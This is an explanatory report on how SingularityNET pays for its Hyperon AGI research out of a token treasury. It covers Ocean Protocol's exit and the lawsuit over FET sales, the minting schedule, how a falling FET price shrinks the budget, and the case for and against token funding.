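The defendants are the Ocean Protocol Foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, McConaghy, Bruce Pon and Christina Pon, another co-founder. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* sets out the main allegations. The plaintiffs say that Ocean presented OceanDAO as independent when a small group controlled it. They allege that FET and AGIX holders approved the merger believing that the community tokens were reserved for rewards. According to the complaint, the defendants then sold about 263 million FET, more than 10 per cent of the circulating supply, which pushed down the token's price.

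The plaintiffs want the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of other token holders. Their claims include fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. Besides damages, they seek orders that would undo transactions and make the defendants give up their profits.

Preston Byrne, the Ocean Protocol Foundation's lawyer, said the suit seemed "designed for consumption on social media" and the foundation would fight it. SingularityNET did not join as a plaintiff. Goertzel told CryptoSlate that some of Ocean's actions had "very unpleasantly surprised" him, but that he would leave the legal side to the lawyers.

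In February 2026, the Ocean founders asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025), they argue that a Manhattan court has no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over a decentralised organisation. As of late May, Law360 had reported no ruling by Judge Dale E. Ho. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction would end the case against the founders in New York without settling whether they misused the tokens.

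### The alliance and its token in 2026

Ocean's departure left SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS as members. Forkast still described the alliance as active after an AGI conference in late July 2026.

The FET token never fully became ASI. The partners had planned to rename it in mid-July 2024, two weeks after conversion began, and to move it to an upgraded network. But the alliance did not replace the FET contract on Ethereum, and exchanges still traded the token as FET in mid-2026, according to Datawallet. The data service Tokenomist was still using the FET ticker in November 2026. Many other data services now list the token under the alliance's name, which is why some reports say the name changed.

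## How does token money pay for Hyperon, and how dependable is it?

SingularityNET pays for Hyperon mainly from its treasury. It can sell tokens and spend the money on salaries and computers, or give the tokens directly to outside researchers. The budget therefore depends on the price of FET, which fell by about 92 per cent between its 2024 peak and October 2025. SingularityNET does not appear to publish full accounts, so outsiders cannot tell what Hyperon costs in total.

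### Where the tokens come from

SingularityNET kept its own treasury after the 2024 merger, but the token exchange that Mayer Brown (2024) described left that treasury dependent on FET instead of AGIX. Heavy selling of FET by Fetch.ai or Ocean could now shrink SingularityNET's budget.

SingularityNET also had new tokens to release, because the change from AGI to AGIX had doubled the maximum supply. In its announcement of the change, SingularityNET said it would mint the second billion tokens on the Cardano blockchain, lock them, and release them "at an exponentially decreasing rate".

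Token holders had approved the move to Cardano and the new tokens with more than 90 per cent of the vote, according to AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano*. The article reports 187,794,269 "members" in favour. This is almost certainly a count of tokens, since votes depended on holdings, and it equals about 19 per cent of the supply at the time.

The release schedule gives a rough idea of how much money minting could raise. Each monthly issue is 1.5 per cent smaller than the last and equals 1.5 per cent of the tokens still locked. The data service CapEdge put the total supply at 1.27 billion AGIX in about June 2024, which left 730 million locked. The next month's issue would have been about 11 million AGIX, or 4.7 million FET after conversion.

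That monthly issue was worth nearly $11 million at the FET price of early May 2024. By October 2025 it would have shrunk to about 3.7 million FET, worth about $1 million. Hyperon could receive only part of these amounts, because SingularityNET divides new tokens among several uses, including its grant programme.

### Could the marketplace pay instead?

In 2020 Goertzel hoped that a successful marketplace could one day fund OpenCog. That would be a sounder basis for research than selling tokens, because customers who find a service useful keep paying for it. There is little sign that the marketplace has come to fund OpenCog. SingularityNET does not appear to have published the marketplace's fees or the income from its other customers, and neither seems to be an important source of money for Hyperon.

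The marketplace would need to be large to fund research. If SingularityNET kept 5 per cent of every payment, for example, customers would have to spend $20 million a month to produce $1 million for research. They would also need a reason to buy there rather than from an ordinary cloud company. The finance researcher Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading AI tokens and found that many of the platforms do most of their computing off the blockchain and have limited intelligence on it. Customers of these platforms may get much the same service as they would from a conventional supplier, but the transaction also involves a token.

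After the release of Hyperon Alpha 1, Goertzel still spoke of paying demand as something in the future. When DL News asked where the first real demand for ASI:Chain would appear, he said he expected "early traction" from agents that buy computing power and memory. ASI:Chain, the alliance's main new product, was still in testing, and his answer means it was not yet a source of income. His answer doesn't show how the older marketplace was doing.

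He expected those agents to pay in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. Stablecoin income would be much easier to budget with than income in FET. It would also weaken the original link between the services and the token, since customers could use the network without buying FET. SingularityNET's research might then gain a steadier income while its treasury gained little.

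### What SingularityNET has spent

The foundation's own teams have done most of the work on Hyperon's core, and the largest gap in the public record is how much those teams cost. SingularityNET's advisory council wrote in the 2024 Decentralization Blueprint that spending on infrastructure and development kept growing, while work on ethics and safety received "almost nothing". The council wanted the community to control a growing share of the budget, and it wanted grant programmes to take over some of the development.

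In a 2024 call for proposals, SingularityNET offered outside researchers $1.25 million for work in 14 areas, or about $89,000 per area. That could pay a small team for some months, or one researcher for perhaps a year. All of the money was meant for Hyperon and related research, which makes this the clearest case of token money reaching the project. But how much researchers actually receive depends on how many proposals succeed and whether the teams finish the work.

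SingularityNET's regular grant programme, Deep Funding, supports many kinds of AI project. A grant for a medical or language service helps Hyperon only if the team builds on it, so the programme's total spending is a poor measure of support for Hyperon.

The largest announced sum was the $53 million SingularityNET put towards a supercomputer and modular data centres for AGI research, reported in Decrypt's *SingularityNET Puts $53 Million Toward an AI ‘Supercomputer’ and New Data Centers*. This was 42 times the budget of the call for Hyperon proposals. Hyperon needs computers to run a large Atomspace, but neural networks and paying customers need them too, and SingularityNET has not made clear how it divides the machines among them. It is also unclear how much of the $53 million SingularityNET paid from its own treasury, or in what currency.

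SingularityNET's computing business, Singularity Compute, appointed Joe Honan as chief executive in September 2025, according to IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories*. If the business sells computing power to outsiders, it could bring in income for SingularityNET, but it would also have a reason to give paying customers priority over Hyperon's researchers.

Funding announced in dollars can still be paid in tokens. If a grant promises $50,000 and SingularityNET converts it on the day of payment, SingularityNET must hand over more tokens if the price has fallen. If the grant promises a fixed number of tokens, the researcher bears the risk of a fall in price.

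SingularityNET's volunteer ambassadors have dealt with the second arrangement. The group that handles the programme's payments asked for another 9,169 AGIX for the last quarter of 2025 in SingularityNET Ambassador Program's *Treasury Guild Proposal Request*. At the merger's conversion rate, that amount would have been worth about $9,000 in May 2024 but was worth about $1,000 in October 2025. The volunteers discussed the token price and exchange rate while planning the quarter in late August 2025, and returned to the AGIX rate the following week.

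### Ocean's allegation

After leaving the alliance, Ocean alleged that SingularityNET had minted $100 million in tokens since the merger and was spending $6 million a month. Ocean was then defending itself against the accusation that its own sales had pushed down the price of FET, so it had a motive to point to other sellers.

SingularityNET does not appear to have answered the figures in public. In *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, the ASI Alliance declined to argue with Ocean "line‑by‑line" and wrote only about Ocean's tokens. It asked Ocean for corporate documents, the names of the ultimate owners and the rules for removing directors, calling these "standard transparency items". Similar information about SingularityNET's treasury would help settle Ocean's allegation.

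The $100 million is possible but looks high. If SingularityNET kept to its release schedule, it minted about 157 million AGIX between June 2024 and October 2025, equal to 68 million FET. Those tokens would have been worth $100 million only at an average price of about $1.47 per FET. FET was above that in May 2024 but had fallen to less than half of it by July 2025. Minting $100 million worth at October's price of $0.26 would have taken about 890 million AGIX, more than the 730 million left.

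Published supply figures don't settle the matter. CoinMarketCap's undated page *SingularityNET price* gives a total of 1.37 billion AGIX, 100 million more than CapEdge's figure for June 2024. The difference could reflect about nine or ten months of scheduled minting, but data services count supply differently. The exchange Coinone put it at 1.3 billion in July 2023, which is more than CapEdge's figure for the following June.

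Spending $6 million a month would have used up the $36 million from the 2017 token sale in six months. It would pay 600 people $10,000 a month, far more people than Hyperon's core team could plausibly need. Computing could account for much of the spending, since the $53 million for computing would come to $4.4 million a month if SingularityNET spent it over a single year. So even if Ocean's figure is right, most of the money may have gone to things other than Hyperon.

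Ocean's two figures are consistent, since $6 million a month for the 16 months after the merger comes to $96 million. Their agreement adds little support, because Ocean may have calculated one from the other.

An analyst could test the minting claim more directly by using blockchain records to trace newly minted tokens that SingularityNET sent to exchanges, as Bubblemaps (2025) did for Ocean's FET from wallet to wallet. The spending claim is harder to check, since salaries and computing bills paid from a bank account don't appear on a blockchain.

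### What a fall in the price does to the budget

Programmers and computer suppliers mostly set their prices in ordinary money, so when FET falls, SingularityNET needs more tokens to pay the same bill. The table shows how many tokens it would need to pay a bill of $1 million a month at different FET prices, and how long a hypothetical treasury of 50 million FET would last if the price then stayed the same.

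| Date | Price of FET | FET needed for $1 million | How long 50 million FET would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 peak | $3.22 | 311,000 | 161 months |
| 8 May 2024 | $2.28 | 439,000 | 114 months |
| 1 July 2025 | $0.67 | 1.49 million | 34 months |
| 13 August 2025 | $0.74 | 1.35 million | 37 months |
| 21 October 2025 | $0.26 | 3.85 million | 13 months |

The peak price comes from press reports, and the May price from FXStreet's *FET suffers 2% decline as whales deposit Fetch.AI tokens to exchanges* (2024). The July price follows from the value Unchained reported for Ocean's converted tokens. The August price is a minimum, based on the FET that the fitness equipment company Interactive Strength (2025) held that day. The October price comes from a transfer to the exchange Binance in Bubblemaps's collection of posts. By October 2025, a treasury that seemed large enough for 13 years of research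 at the peak would have covered 13 months.

Selling more tokens can make the problem worse. Suppose buyers on an exchange are offering to take 1 million FET at $0.26, another million at $0.25, and so on down, one cent at a time. The first four offers would raise only $980,000, so a seller who needs $1 million at once would have to sell about 4.09 million FET, rather than the 3.85 million needed if every token sold at $0.26. The best remaining offer would then be $0.22. Unless new buyers arrive, next month's bill will take still more tokens, and the tokens left in the treasury will be worth less.

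Sellers can limit this effect by spreading sales over weeks or using a dealer to find private buyers. Traders may still react if they see a large holder preparing to sell. FXStreet reported in May 2024 that FET fell by more than 2 per cent on a day when large holders moved tokens to Binance, though falls of that size are common for cryptocurrencies.

Ocean's case gives a rough idea of the scale of the losses. Bubblemaps valued Ocean's FET at 67 cents per token on conversion and 44 cents by the time of the transfers to Binance and a private dealer. Ocean's own selling probably contributed to the fall, but the wider crypto market also affects FET's price, and the two valuations don't show how much each contributed.

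### Reserves and hedging

The simplest protection is to sell some tokens while the price is high and keep the proceeds in cash or stablecoins. An organisation with a year's expenses in cash can get through a bad market without selling tokens. It gives up some profit if the token keeps rising, and it has to trust the bank or the company behind the stablecoin.

Polkadot, another blockchain project, publishes accounts that show both the risk and a partial remedy. The *2025-Q3 Polkadot Treasury Report* values its treasury at $114 million, or 27.8 million of its DOT tokens. The treasury held $6.6 million in stablecoins and had set aside another $13 million in DOT to buy more stablecoins automatically. It spent $17 million that quarter, so the stablecoins alone would cover a little over a month at that rate.

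Three months later, the *2025-Q4 Polkadot Treasury Report* valued the treasury at 32 million DOT, about 15 per cent more, but only $58 million. The fall in DOT's price had halved the budget even though the treasury had not run down its tokens. The stablecoins kept almost all their value, at $6.4 million, but were too small a part of the treasury to make much difference.

SingularityNET could also hedge by making a second investment that gains value when FET falls. One such investment is a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If SingularityNET had bought the right to sell FET at $2 until the end of 2025, it could have sold at that price in October instead of accepting $0.26. Such protection is expensive for a volatile token, and few traders may be willing to sell enough of it. Token holders might also take hedging as a sign that the foundation expected a fall.

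SingularityNET's cash holdings and any hedging are not publicly known, but they matter more than the number of tokens in its treasury. If it sold enough AGIX in early 2024, before the merger, Hyperon's budget could have stayed almost intact for the next two years.

Work on Hyperon continued after FET had lost most of its value. SingularityNET and its partners released Hyperon Alpha 1 in November 2025, and there were no prominent reports of staff cuts. But developers had done most of the work on that release before the October low, so any effect of that fall would appear later. In 2026 Goertzel sought investors for OpenBGI, his proposed new home for Hyperon, which suggests that he did not expect token money to be enough for his larger plans.

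### Is this a good way to fund AGI research?

The best argument for token funding is that it paid for research that had attracted only small grants before 2017. Most commercial AI investment has since gone into large neural networks. Hyperon's developers want to combine these networks with, in Goertzel's words to the ASI Alliance, "logic systems, evolutionary learning and whatever else their imagination cooks up". A venture investor would probably have asked for a product long before the developers finished a new programming language and rebuilt the Atomspace.

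Token buyers also have much less power over the research than investors do. They usually get no seat on the board and can't demand their money back when a project is late, so money that SingularityNET has already raised and converted into dollars is quite dependable. Goertzel also argues that ASI:Chain could let open contributors earn money without depending on "the proprietary rails of hyperscalers", the largest cloud computing companies. That argument is about future earnings from the network, not about selling tokens to people who hope the price will rise.

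The main objection is that a treasury's value depends on what traders think of the token, and they may know or care little about the research. Interactive Strength, which described itself as the largest publicly traded company with a treasury of AI-focused tokens, had revenue of $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2025 and held more than $50 million in FET by mid-August. At October's price, that holding would have been worth about $17.5 million. Purchases like this can raise SingularityNET's budget quickly, but the demand can disappear just as quickly for reasons unrelated to Hyperon.

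This gives the organisations a reason to spend time and money on publicity. On its website, the ASI Alliance promotes the headline "FET Flames Up as ASI Alliance’s $50M ‘Earn & Burn’ Ignites Price Surge". Burning (destroying) tokens may help a research treasury if the remaining tokens gain enough value, but burned tokens can't be used to pay programmers.

Public discussion of the project is also less independent than it might seem. Before interviewing Goertzel and McConaghy about the merger, the host of The Jim Rutt Show told listeners that he had long held both AGIX and OCEAN (*Transcript of EP 260*). Not every commentator who owns a token will disclose it.

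Venture-funded companies also exaggerate, and academics have to promote their work to win grants. But an investor or a grant committee can examine a project privately for months and then commit money for several years. A token's price changes every minute, and a bold promise about AGI can raise it long before anyone can test the software. SingularityNET's advisory council feared that the "huge financial incentives to push ahead" would leave too little room for people who warned about the dangers of AGI.

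Token funding also moves much of the financial risk to the public. Someone who bought $1,000 of FET at the 2024 peak had about $81 left in October 2025. Such a loss is harder on a supporter who put savings into one token than on a professional investor who can spread risk across many companies. The research may still be worth having, but those buyers helped support the price at which SingularityNET could sell its tokens, and Hyperon's software is free to everyone, including people who bought no tokens.
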